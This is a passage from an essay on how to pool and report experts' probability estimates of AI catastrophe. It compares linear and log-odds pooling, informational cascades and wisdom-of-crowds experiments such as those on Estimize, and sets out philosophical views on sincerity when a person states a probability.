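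The two rules differ most when someone gives an extreme estimate. One example is an equally weighted set of 50% for Hinton's impression, 20% for Bengio, 5% for the survey median, 0.01% for LeCun and 95% for Yudkowsky.

| Estimates pooled | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 5%, 0.01%, 95% | 34% | 11% |
| The same, with 1% instead of 0.01% | 34% | 23% |
| The same, with 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 34% | 5% |
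| 50%, 20%, 5%, 95% | 42.5% | 41% |

Without LeCun's estimate, linear and log-odds pooling give nearly the same result. With it, the log-odds pool depends heavily on how small his number is, while the linear pool barely changes. If he has grounds for one in ten thousand rather than one in a hundred, the pool ought to reflect them. But if he picked 0.01% to mean "negligible", his choice of wording has halved the log-odds pool. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given 0%, and a single 0% brings a log-odds pool down to zero whatever everyone else thinks. Linear pooling has the opposite weakness, because one high estimate can dominate it. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the linear pool is 0.51%, about fifty times what nearly all of them believe, while the log-odds pool stays at about 0.01%.

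Linear pooling is right for someone who thinks one of the estimates is the correct one to hold but doesn't know which, and who weights each estimate by the chance that it is correct. Log-odds pooling suits people who expect more evidence, because it gives the same result whether they pool before or after updating. Suppose two people put the probability of catastrophe at 50% and 5%, and new evidence, which both read the same way, multiplies the odds by four. Their estimates rise to 80% and 17.4%. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 48.7% if they pool after updating and 60.3% if they pool before. Log-odds pooling with equal weights gives 47.9% in either order.

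Neither rule can give an answer outside the range of the original estimates. This is a fault when people have separate evidence. In Finney's coin example, two people who each said 1/2 should both have moved to 1. Elga also says his view does not always call for averaging, because the right response depends on what one knew about the other person beforehand.

### Whose numbers go into the average

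The choice of peers can matter even more than the rule. In the table below, an impression of 50% gets half the weight, and the estimates from one group share the other half equally.

| Group | Its estimates | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 5% (median) | 28% | 19% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (median) | 26% | 13% |
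| Hinton's fellow Turing laureates, Bengio and LeCun | 20%, 0.01% | 30% | 7% |
| Three safety researchers: Christiano, Dan Hendrycks and David Duvenaud | 50%, 80%, 85% | 61% | 63% |

These figures don't all describe the same event, and the three safety researchers were hand-picked from people willing to publish a number, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, a researcher who starts at 50% could end up anywhere from 7% to 63%, depending on which well-informed people they defer to.

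Each group has a claim to be the right one. AI researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers have spent the most time on the question, and forecasters have records that others can check. Lewis admits that this is a problem for modesty. In the early 1940s, he suggests, explosives experts would have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said the opposite. An outsider had to decide whether the question was about explosives or physics, which is already part of answering it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's version of the equal weight view, notes that people in everyday disagreements find it hard to tell whether they are peers. Matheson accepts that the view leads to scepticism in these cases as well as in idealised ones.

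Elga's answer lets people keep more of their opinions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and what part rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of it. So Ann doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is on abortion, and Elga's rule doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view. Disagreements about AI are often like this. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 0.01% usually also disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive, whether it would try to take control, and whether people could stop it.

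One worry is that people will then defer only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that friends who share an outlook still disagree on particular questions, and that his view requires far more deference than most people show. His reply is less reassuring for AI, where people who disagree on one question tend to disagree on related ones. But some of the related claims are about events within a few years, and a researcher can use those to judge reliability without relying on her own view of catastrophe. Robins did this when he judged the superforecasters less reliable because of their forecast about the mathematics olympiad.

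The independence of other people's opinions matters as well as their reliability. Lewis compares pooled opinions to guesses at how many sweets are in a jar. If the guesses are independent and unbiased, the average of 100 of them has an error about ten times smaller than a typical guess. But if half the variance in people's errors comes from something they share, such as having learned the subject from the same few writers, the average of 100 guesses still has about 71% of the error of a single guess, and asking a thousand more people would barely reduce it. When a few people have influenced all the rest, it is easy to count the same opinion several times.

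Schoenfield (2023) points out in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* that people's religious, moral and political beliefs are remarkably similar to those of their parents and friends. To regard a belief as formed arbitrarily, in her sense, is to think that the person would have been just as likely to form it whether or not it was true. If someone's estimate of AI risk depends entirely on which social circle they joined at university, it is no evidence about AI, and others should give it no weight. Most estimates are probably not that arbitrary. But agreement among safety researchers who have read the same few books, or among engineers who have spent their careers in the same companies, is weaker evidence than agreement among as many people who formed their views independently. Hinton and LeCun are at opposite ends of the range, but this can hardly be because they learned the subject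 in separate circles, since LeCun worked in Hinton's group as a young researcher.

### When deference raises the number

Anyone whose impression is lower than that of the people they trust should raise their estimate. Hinton's second number was lower than his first, but deference can also move an estimate up. Beatrice has to go up from 0.4 to 0.6 for the same reason that Adam has to come down.

An AI researcher who has looked at the arguments and finds them weak might put the risk at 1%. Suppose she regards Bengio, at 20%, and the typical respondent in the 2023 survey, at 5%, as about as well informed as she is. If she gives all three estimates the same weight, she gets 8.7% by linear pooling and 4.9% by log-odds pooling. She might instead give AI safety researchers less weight because she thinks they entered the field partly because they were already worried. If her own impression were 2%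 and she gave 30% weight to a safety researcher who says 30%, she would get 10.4% by linear pooling and 4.8% by log-odds pooling. In each case she could truthfully say that the arguments don't persuade her and that she believes the risk is more than twice as high as they suggest to her.

The choice of pooling rule matters most for someone whose estimate is close to zero. If LeCun, at 0.01%, gave Hinton's 50% a tenth of the weight, linear pooling would raise his estimate to about 5%, which is 500 times his original figure. Log-odds pooling would raise it to only 0.025%. So anyone who favours linear pooling and thinks Hinton was right to lower his estimate because LeCun disagrees must also think LeCun should raise his by a much larger factor, unless they have a reason to trust LeCun's judgement far more than Hinton's.

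## Which number helps a listener who hears from many experts?

A researcher who defers sensibly to others usually ends up with a better belief than she started with. But if she tells a journalist only that belief, he hears a mix of her own view and the views of everyone she deferred to. This does no harm if he asks only her. If he also calls five of her colleagues, and each has already taken the others into account, he may treat the six answers as independent when they are closer to a single opinion repeated.

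### Disagreement that disappears

Suppose that Carol, Peter and Ruth all start out thinking there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each then studies something that the other two haven't seen. Carol's evidence multiplies the odds by 9. Peter's and Ruth's evidence points the other way, and each piece divides the odds by 3. Once the three have told each other everything, the odds are

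1/9 × 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9,

which is 10% again.

| Researcher | Effect of her or his evidence on the odds | Impression | Credence after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | × 9 | 50% | 10% |
| Peter | ÷ 3 | 3.6% | 10% |
| Ruth | ÷ 3 | 3.6% | 10% |

All three experts have reasoned correctly, and each should bet at 10%. But a listener who asks what they believe hears 10% three times. He will probably conclude that they agree and that nobody has found out much, because three people who had learned nothing would also say 10%.

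This matters if some of the evidence turns out to be faulty. If Carol's experiment had a bug and shows nothing, the answer drops to 1.2%. If Peter and Ruth unknowingly relied on the same study, it should count only once, and the answer rises to 25%. A listener who has heard 50%, 3.6% and 3.6% can tell that somebody has strong evidence and will want to ask Carol what she found, whereas hearing 10% three times gives him no particular reason to ask about anyone's evidence.

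### The same evidence counted three times

Now suppose the three start from 10% again, but each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 3. Each then has an impression of 25%. When they share their evidence, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, so all three correctly move to 75%.

Three researchers who started from 10% each tell a listener 75%, and each estimate already reflects all three researchers' evidence. The listener knows where they started, so he can see that the odds rose from 1:9 to 3:1, a factor of 27. If he treats the estimates as independent findings, he multiplies the starting odds by 27 three times and gets 2,187:1, or about 99.95%. This counts each researcher's evidence three times.

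The right answer in this table is 75%, and how wrong a listener is depends on what he does with the numbers. Few people multiply odds in their heads, but people make the same mistake informally when they are impressed that many experts have reached the same alarming figure.

| What the listener does | Three impressions of 25% | Three credences of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one researcher | 25% | 75% |
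| Averages all three | 25% | 75% |
| Treats each number as separate evidence | 75% | 99.95% |

Impressions are the right numbers to give only to a listener who combines the evidence behind them. A listener who averages them gets 25%, because the average doesn't reflect how three separate pieces of evidence add up. By these calculations, most listeners are better off with credences.

But the sums assume that the researchers exchanged all their evidence and did the arithmetic perfectly. In practice, people often hear each other's numbers one at a time, without the evidence, and adjust roughly. Suppose Carol, Peter and Ruth have the impressions from the earlier example, 50%, 3.6% and 3.6%, and speak in turn. After the first, each gives half the weight to their own impression and half to the average of the numbers already stated. The first speaker's impression then gets nearly two-thirds of the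 weight in the group's average. If Carol speaks first, they say 50%, 27% and 21%, which averages 33%. If she speaks last, they say 3.6%, 3.6% and 27%, which averages 11%. If all three had written down their impressions before anyone spoke, those would have averaged 19%, whatever the speaking order.

### Cascades

In the extreme case, later speakers tell the listener nothing new. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this an informational cascade. In a cascade, a person who has seen what others did is right to copy them, whatever his own information suggests. In their example, a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too, since he can't be sure of his own judgement. If he does, a referee at a third journal has even more reason to reject it.

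Their simplest model has people standing in a queue, each deciding whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue and can see what the people ahead chose, but not their clues. The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue conflicts with her choice, he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Even if the third person's clue is unfavourable, it only cancels out the first person's clue, and the second person's choice is still evidence for adopting. So he adopts regardless of his clue. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was, as is everybody after her.

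If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formulas in the paper imply that a queue of a thousand people settles on the right choice about 75% of the time, hardly better than the first person's 70%. If they had told each other their clues, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered a queue in which people can see the earlier clues. A bad start in that queue corrects itself, because people further back see each new clue even when the person who holds it acts against it. An inside-view impression is like a clue, and an all-things-considered credence is more like a choice.

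The comparison with a cascade isn't exact, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. If Carol says 25% and Peter, having heard her, says 50%, a careful listener who knows that both began at 10% can work out that Peter's evidence multiplied the odds by 3. A true cascade needs cruder statements, but public statements about AI often are crude, such as "10 to 20%" or "a serious risk", and listeners seldom know who had heard from whom before speaking. If a researcher's own evidence would move her from 14% to 17%, she still says "10 to 20%", and listeners learn nothing from her evidence.

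### Experiments on hiding other people's answers

Experiments can test whether real groups lose much in this way, and the diversity prediction theorem, an algebraic identity, helps in interpreting them. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their squared errors, 36 and 4, average 20. Their average guess is 8, which has a squared error of 4, or 20 minus the variance of 16. If they then see each other's answers and move to 7 and 9, both are closer to the truth and their average squared error falls to 5, but their average guess is still 8. Someone who consults them now hears two similar guesses, and the truth no longer lies between them.

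Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found roughly this among 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. After each round, a group saw its members' average answer for two of the questions, every member's answer for another two, and no one else's answers for the remaining two.

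Before the students saw each other's answers, the groups did well if judged by the geometric mean of their answers. For the murder question, the geometric mean was 174 and the true figure was 198, while the ordinary average was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. When students saw each other's answers, their answers became much more similar, but the error of the group's average barely changed. The true value also ended up about one place further from the middle of the twelve ranked answers. The students became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers, although the group was no more accurate.

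If the answers drew together and the average stayed about as accurate, the theorem implies that a typical student's answer moved nearer the truth. Seeing other people's answers therefore helped the students, but it was bad for anyone who wanted to consult the group. Lorenz and colleagues had in mind a government that asks several specialists for advice. If all the answers cluster around a wrong value, the government becomes more confident in a mistake.

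The answers to these questions could be looked up in a book, and the groups were small. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people with more at stake, the users of Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Users could normally see the current average and everyone else's forecasts before entering their own. Da and Huang had records of which pages users viewed for 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Users who had looked at other people's forecasts made more accurate forecasts themselves, but the average forecast was less accurate when more users had looked.

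People may look at others' forecasts only when they have no ideas of their own, so this pattern alone doesn't show that looking caused the loss. In 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with the company to test this. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users had to forecast before they could see the other Estimize forecasts, though they could still see the Wall Street average. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate than the average of the others in 62 of 103 announcements.

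That advantage is real but moderate. If the two averages were equally good, luck alone would produce 62 or more wins about one time in 40. Da and Huang report a chance below one in 10,000, which a plain count of wins doesn't support.

In a pilot with 13 stocks, users made blind forecasts and could then revise them immediately. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two, and tied for one. Many of the differences were tiny. For Facebook the errors were 2.27 and 2.36 cents a share, and for Apple they differed by a hundredth of a cent. By a crude sum of the differences, the blind averages were better by a total of 3.2 cents on those ten stocks and worse by the same total on the other two. The pilot therefore shows that blind averages are usually more accurate, but not that they are much more accurate.

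The experiments convinced Estimize, and in November 2015 it began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own. For the same 1,641 stocks, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 56.67% of the time before the experiments and 64.11% of the time in the year after the change. Something else may have changed on the site between the two periods, but the randomised experiment also supports hiding forecasts.

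Da and Huang also looked at influential users, whose forecasts many others viewed. They were no more accurate than other users, but when they forecast above or below the current average, the final average tended to move in the same direction. If this holds for AI, a famous researcher's estimate can pull other people's estimates towards it without being better founded. That is a reason for other researchers to settle on their own estimates before reading those of someone like Hinton.

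### Reasons are not the same as numbers

It would be absurd for researchers to stop talking to each other. Crooked Timber's *Collective Wisdom* (2011) quotes a good objection to the idea that a crowd is wise only when its members are isolated. If averaging independent guesses fully explained collective intelligence, the argument goes, science would go faster if scientists didn't read each other's papers.

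The Zurich students and the Estimize users saw other people's numbers without their reasons, so deference harmed the average in those experiments. An impression takes in other people's arguments but leaves out deference, so these results do less to weaken the case for reporting impressions.

Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, write that most tests have not found dramatic advantages for groups whose members share information before judging, though idealised examples imply that there should be some. Seeing only other people's numbers doesn't always hurt. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports in a footnote that the group's error fell slightly among students who saw the average of everyone's answers. Most students guess too low on such questions, but a few enormous guesses had raised the average, so it happened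 to pull them in the right direction. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces an earlier experiment's results with a mathematical model, concludes that influence can help or harm depending on how diverse and how accurate a group is at the start.

Experiments show that a listener usually can't tell how much independent thought lies behind a set of similar numbers. For AI risk, the listener can't find out later either, because the question may not resolve for decades. The experiments don't show that a group's average always gets worse when its members defer to each other.

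### Correcting for what everyone already knows

Researchers who report their impressions still share any errors they picked up from the same few writers. Suppose a large group wants to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, and the true rate is 70%. Everyone has watched the same ten tosses, five of which landed heads, and each person has also watched ten private tosses, which average seven heads. If everyone weighs all twenty tosses equally, the typical estimate is 60%, and the group's average stays near 60% however large the group is.

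Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking people for two numbers: their own estimate, and their guess at the average estimate of everybody else. A typical person in the coin group thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so expects that other people's private tosses came out at about 60%. Mixed with the shared 50%, that makes 55%, which is her guess at the others' average. The gap between 60% and 55% shows that private evidence is pulling people upwards. The simplest version of the method, minimal pivoting, moves the average further in the same direction, by the size of the gap:

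corrected estimate = average own estimate + (average own estimate − average guess about others)

Here that gives 60 + (60 − 55) = 65%, which is closer to the truth, but the correction is still too small. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposed doubling the correction, which here gives exactly 70%. Rilling proved that, within the standard model of large crowds, this is the largest multiple of the gap that never does worse than the plain average in expectation.

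Rilling compared seven methods on twelve existing datasets, including guesses at calories and grocery prices, coin tosses, trivia and basketball results. Minimal pivoting had a smaller error than the plain average in all twelve, by 29% for one kind of coin experiment but by less than 1% for the early rounds of a basketball tournament. Rilling's own method also beat the plain average in all twelve, and it did best of all the methods in eight of them. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, since he designed that method, but the advantage of pivoting over the plain average seems reliable for questions like these.

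Palley and Soll's method would be easy to add to a survey of AI researchers. Hinton may already have given the two numbers it needs, if his 50% was his own view and his 10 to 20% described other people's views. But the method only works with such pairs from many people.

Pivoting can work badly for rare events. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, minimal pivoting worked best for coins close to 50% and less well for coins close to 0 or 100%. Suppose that researchers put the risk at 5% on average, and think their colleagues put it at 11%. Minimal pivoting gives 5 + (5 − 11) = −1%, which isn't a probability. Rilling moves such results to the nearest possible value, here 0, but that wouldn't show that AI is safe. Researchers may also misjudge each other's views, because the colleagues they talk to are not a random sample of the field.

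### Reporting norms

A less technical remedy is for researchers to say which kind of number they are giving. Aird suggested this in the 2021 post that gave the two numbers their short definition. He also suggested keeping track of one's independent impression separately from one's all-things-considered belief, and being willing to state the impression even when it differs from what people with more expertise think. He wanted to avoid information cascades. He makes his own decisions using the all-things-considered belief. For instance, his impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he gave the idea less weight when choosing what to work on, but he still mentioned it to others.

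An unlabelled credence misleads other researchers as well as the public. Suppose Carol, Peter and Ruth each have separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 3. Carol says 25%. Peter combines her evidence with his own and says 50%. If Ruth knows he has done this, she adds her own evidence and correctly reaches 75%. If she mistakes 50% for his impression, she thinks his evidence alone multiplied the odds by 9, and she ends up at 90%. *Stop talking about p(doom)* says that one way people misunderstand each other's estimates is that the listener may not know whether a figure is an inside view or the speaker's final probability.

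*EA Concepts*, a draft entry written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, recommends that people share their impressions first and their credences afterwards. It describes two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max, whose impressions of the chance of rain are 60% and 80%. Aaron shares his 60% first. Max averages the two numbers and tells Aaron 70%. Aaron then averages that with his own 60% and gets 65%, which counts his impression twice because Max's 70% already included it. If Max had told him 80%, both would have ended at 70%.

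Readers of the draft liked the idea. One remarked that people widely agree with the principle but rarely follow it, and the author agreed. He suggested a stock phrase for pausing a conversation so that both sides can say what they thought before it began. People have understandable reasons for not following the principle. Someone whose credence has moved from 50% to 10% may feel silly saying 50%, and a listener who doesn't know the convention may well think she still believes it.

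### Who does the pooling?

These norms suit researchers who will talk for an hour and then combine what they have heard. They work much less well for other listeners, such as a minister who has time for only one adviser. If she hears Carol's impression of 50%, she will plan for a risk five times as large as it should be. If she hears Peter's impression, she will plan for a risk about a third of the right size. She gets the right figure of 10% only if her adviser has already combined the experts' impressions.

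The argument for publishing impressions depends on somebody combining them later. Survey organisers and other researchers do combine answers. A survey is a good place to give an impression, because nobody relies on a single answer from it. Journalists mostly print one person's figure, as most did with Hinton's, or set it beside a critic's objections, which shows readers that people disagree but leaves them to work out what to believe. Wikipedia's table is a partial exception, since a reader could average its entries, although they don't all describe the same event.

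Whether officials pool experts' estimates is harder to judge. Rilling writes that most businesses, researchers and government agencies take the simple mean by default, but he gives no source. If he is right, the number an official needs depends on how the researchers arrived at their credences. If they had fully shared their private evidence, an official who averages would want the credences, as the table of three listeners shows, but if they had only heard each other's numbers, as people did on Estimize, he would probably do better to average their impressions. AI researchers are closer to the Estimize users. Their arguments are mostly public and have already shaped their impressions, so deferring mainly adds the weight of other people's numbers.

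Some evidence suggests that ordinary people pool estimates poorly. Granovskiy et al. (2015) describe experiments in which people could revise their estimates of things like calories after seeing what others had guessed. They adjusted too little, especially when they had many advisers. Legislators may do better because they have staff and more reason to take care. But a legislator who hears six witnesses give six probabilities is in the situation where people make the least use of advice. She may remember the number from the witness who impressed her most and treat it as the answer.

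A listener who hears from many experts gains most from the first few opinions. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that going from one person's estimate to the average of two improves accuracy as much as going from 10 people to 50. The gain depends on the two people having different perspectives, so that one may guess too high where the other guesses too low. A reporter who has Hinton's estimate and time for one more call would therefore do better to call someone from a different background than another of his admirers, and to ask what that person thought of the danger before hearing Hinton's view.

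## What does a person who states a probability claim to believe?

A researcher who tells a reporter the estimate she held before hearing Hinton's view gives him a useful number, but he may print it as what she now believes. Whether she has misled him depends partly on what people mean when they state a probability. "Fifty percent" could be the estimate she reached by her own reasoning or the credence she would bet on, and he can't tell which from the words alone.

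Philosophers usually discuss sincerity in connection with lying. On the standard definition, a person lies if she asserts something she believes to be false. By asserting a claim, she presents herself as believing it, so the assertion is insincere if she doesn't. This works for "the package has arrived" but not for probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% hasn't asserted that a catastrophe will or won't happen, so it is unclear what she would have to disbelieve to be lying.

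### The gap between the number stated and the number held

In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain it has none, he is lying. If he thinks it probably has them, he isn't lying, though he sounds surer than he is. If he thinks it probably doesn't, most people would call him a liar, but under the standard definition he isn't one, because he doesn't fully believe his statement is false. Marsili therefore counts an assertion as a lie when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true.

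George could also have said "certainly", "probably" or "perhaps", each of which expresses a degree of confidence. Marsili calls an assertion insincere if the confidence it expresses differs significantly from the speaker's. Suppose George has a credence of 0.75. If "certainly" stands for 1 and "perhaps" for 0.5, both words are 0.25 away from his credence, but people tend to judge "certainly" more harshly. Marsili's explanation is that "certainly" commits George more firmly to the claim, whereas "perhaps" can weaken it to a suggestion.

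This may be why a researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is 50% but says 15% seems cautious rather than dishonest. But the explanation doesn't carry over to numbers, because "a 15% chance" commits a speaker to a figure as firmly as "a 50% chance" does. Her claim also means there is an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 35 points higher than she believes. Whether she has understated or overstated a chance depends only on which outcome she mentions, so giving a low number doesn't in itself make her more honest.

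Small gaps between the probability a person states and her actual credence shouldn't matter. Marsili points out that if "certainly" literally described how sure the speaker was, someone who was 90% sure and used the word would be saying something she knew to be false. He thinks people normally use such words to express confidence, not to describe it exactly, and the same tolerance makes sense for percentages. A researcher whose credence is 13% and who says 15% has only rounded. *Gradual Lies* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes measuring the degree of a lie by the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief.

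None of this determines whether a researcher's stated probability should match her impression or her all-things-considered credence. If her impression is 50% and her credence is 15%, "50%" matches the impression exactly but is 35 points above the credence.

### Judging a statement by what the listener ends up believing

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, looks instead at the effect a speaker expects to have. On this view, a speaker lies only if she expects a listener who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence than he had before, judged by her own credence. Krauss doesn't say how to measure accuracy. With squared error, the measure used earlier for Adam's oak tree, a speaker with credence c expects a listener with credence x to score

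c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term does not depend on what the listener thinks, so she expects her words to leave him worse off exactly when they move him further from c.

In an example from Krauss, a speaker who is 51% confident in a claim flatly asserts it to a listener who is 50% confident, and the listener's confidence rises to 80%. Given the speaker's credence, the listener's expected squared error has risen by 0.29² − 0.01², or 0.084. Marsili's test doesn't count the assertion as a lie, because the speaker thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be true than false. Krauss thinks the speaker is to blame for the same reason as a liar, which is that she has left the listener with a belief she expects to be less accurate than his old one.

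This test has an odd result when applied to AI risk. Suppose a researcher believes 50% but says 15%, and her listeners adopt 15%. She has misled a listener who started at 40%, because he is now further from what she believes. A listener who started at 1% is now closer to it, so by Krauss's test she hasn't lied to him, although she used the same words to both. Krauss discusses a similar case, in which a speaker at 60% tells a listener at 90% that a claim is false, expecting this to bring him down to about 60%. Krauss replies that the speaker doesn't intend to deceive him, and accepts that the test excuses her even if some people would call this a lie.

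Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, argues that the test gets clear cases wrong. If a man tells a woman something he is certain is false, and she is already certain it is true, he is lying, but he can't make her credence less accurate. Benton also describes two people who are both 80% confident of a claim. One asserts it to the other, expecting him to become slightly surer. She is trying to tell the truth, but she expects to make his credence less accurate, which is what Krauss blames liars for. This second problem is less serious when people state numbers. If she had said "80%", a listener who adopted her figure would have stayed at 80%.

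Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, suggests keeping both ideas for different purposes. Lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, whatever happens to the listener. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and Krauss's measure helps show how bad those attempts are. So a researcher who believes 50% and tells a complacent listener 15% has been insincere, even if the listener ends up better informed. A sincere statement can also leave a listener less well informed if he misunderstands what kind of estimate it is.

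### Sincerely defending a view one doubts

Some philosophers think a person can sincerely state her impression even if her credence is quite different. Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (*Mind*, 2019) discusses philosophers who accept that they should lose confidence when their colleagues disagree. They are irrational if they keep believing their controversial views, but they seem insincere if they give up the beliefs and go on defending the views.

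Barnett suggests that philosophers should hold the views that seem right to them on all their evidence except the agreement and disagreement of other philosophers. This is very close to an inside-view impression. His example is Pat, who thinks the mind is entirely physical. Most of her colleagues come to reject this view, but she finds their arguments weak. Because she trusts them as philosophers, she may conclude that she is probably wrong, and if she had to bet, she should bet on their side. Barnett still considers her a sincere physicalist, because her own thinking led her to the view.

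Setting other kinds of evidence aside doesn't have this effect. A juror may have to ignore a video of the crime because the police obtained it without a warrant. She may decide that the remaining evidence doesn't show guilt, but she won't sincerely think the defendant innocent. The video bears directly on the crime, whereas disagreement gives Pat a reason to distrust her reasoning without showing her where it goes wrong. Her arguments still look sound to her, so she can defend them without feeling that she is tricking anyone.

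Barnett thinks people should take some reasons to distrust themselves into account. If someone on an admissions committee learns that she tends to favour men, she should allow for that when forming her own judgement of an applicant. Similarly, a researcher who knows that she finds vivid scenarios too convincing should correct for this before she states an impression.

Barnett's argument is harder to apply to probabilities. Pat can sincerely say "I'm a physicalist" without saying how likely she thinks physicalism is. If she said she was 70% confident in it when her all-things-considered credence was 40%, she would be misreporting her confidence. Barnett separates holding a view from having a level of confidence in it, and admits that Pat is not fully sincere in one way, because she thinks the rival view is more likely. His argument supports a researcher who says that her own reasoning leads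 to 50%, but not one who says she is 50% confident when she isn't.

### Publishing without belief

Plakias argues in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, as she first did in *Publishing without belief* (2019), that philosophers don't have to believe what they publish. She thinks a rule requiring belief would favour overconfident people, because those who take disagreement seriously would more often find that they had no belief to publish. Referees also judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Plakias thinks a referee who later learned that the author had just defended the opposite view elsewhere should be surprised but shouldn't change the verdict. She agrees that readers expect authors to believe their papers and that most authors do, but she doesn't think those who don't are breaking a rule.

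Will Fleisher, a critic of Plakias, distinguishes claims that authors make to stimulate debate from claims that add to the evidence other people rely on. He thinks authors should believe any claim they want readers to accept on trust. Plakias replies that a single claim can serve both purposes, since an expert may dispute what a student takes as fact.

Her reply is a good reason to be careful with numbers in public. Another safety researcher may take "50%" as an invitation to argue, while a newspaper reader takes it as evidence. The newspaper reader also can't judge the argument on its merits, as a referee would, because a bare percentage comes without one. *Problems with publishing philosophical claims we don't believe* notes that Plakias limits her case to academic philosophy and leaves out public philosophy, journalism and the empirical sciences.

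Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, make a similar case for science. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in journals between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each a bound pair of one positive and one negative charge. He knew that most physicists thought X-rays were pulses in the ether, and that the evidence on balance favoured their view. In 1910 he wrote to Arnold Sommerfeld that his neutral pair seemed the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Two years later an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which ruled his theory out. Dang and Bright think Bragg behaved as a scientist should, because his papers provoked research that physics needed.

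The letter is not strong evidence that Bragg disbelieved his theory, since a person can believe something fairly firmly and still not want to be dogmatic about it. But the argument doesn't depend on whether he did. If scientists could publish only what they believed on all the evidence, including their colleagues' opinions, few would publish anything that contradicted their field.

Dang and Bright suggest that a scientist may put forward a conclusion if her own properly conducted study, together with the earlier work her field expects her to know, would justify her in believing it. This rule leaves out some of her evidence, so the conclusion it permits is close to her inside-view impression. Under it, a researcher whose model of AI development gives a 50% chance of catastrophe could publish that result without believing it.

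The rule covers only scientists addressing other scientists. Dang and Bright apply a different standard to statements made to policy-makers, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment reports. They warn that laypeople who read journals as if they were such reports would conclude that scientists often say false things. In Nautilus, a magazine for general readers, they acknowledged that many people expect scientists to at least believe what they publish. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, sees a danger within universities too, because academics face the same kind of pressure to publish that helps spread misinformation in journalism.

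### When listeners act on the number

A researcher on television is more like an adviser than like Bragg. Viewers may use her number to decide which laws to support, and most of them can't check her reasoning. The best argument for stating only the all-things-considered credence in public is that she is inviting people to act on a number, so it should be one she would act on herself.

One of Barnett's examples supports this. Holly is one of fifty doctors who treat and research an illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disputes, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett thinks Holly should give her patients X, though it may make sense for her to study Y. If a patient asks her which drug is more likely to help him, she would mislead him by answering "Y", even though that is how she reads the data. Barnett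 similarly thinks that a governor should veto a policy he likes if the great majority of experts expect it to do harm, but that if he were on a committee of experts, he should argue for the policy so that his colleagues can find the flaw in his reasoning or change their minds.

But people sometimes want a speaker's own reading of the evidence rather than a number to act on. A patient who asks for a second opinion wants to know what the second doctor makes of the scan. If she says 70% only because the first doctor did, the patient will think two doctors reached that estimate independently. Although she would act on 70% herself, she has misled him about how much evidence he has. So the meaning of a stated probability depends on the question asked, as well as on whether the speaker is addressing the public.

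There may also be cases in which speakers shouldn't give their own beliefs at all. Plakias mentions the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution to her class without believing it. Lackey holds that a person may assert something she doesn't believe if it is reasonable to believe and she asserts it for that reason. A scientist who viewed interviews the same way could defend saying 15% while believing 50%, which would fit one reading of Hinton's remark to METR.

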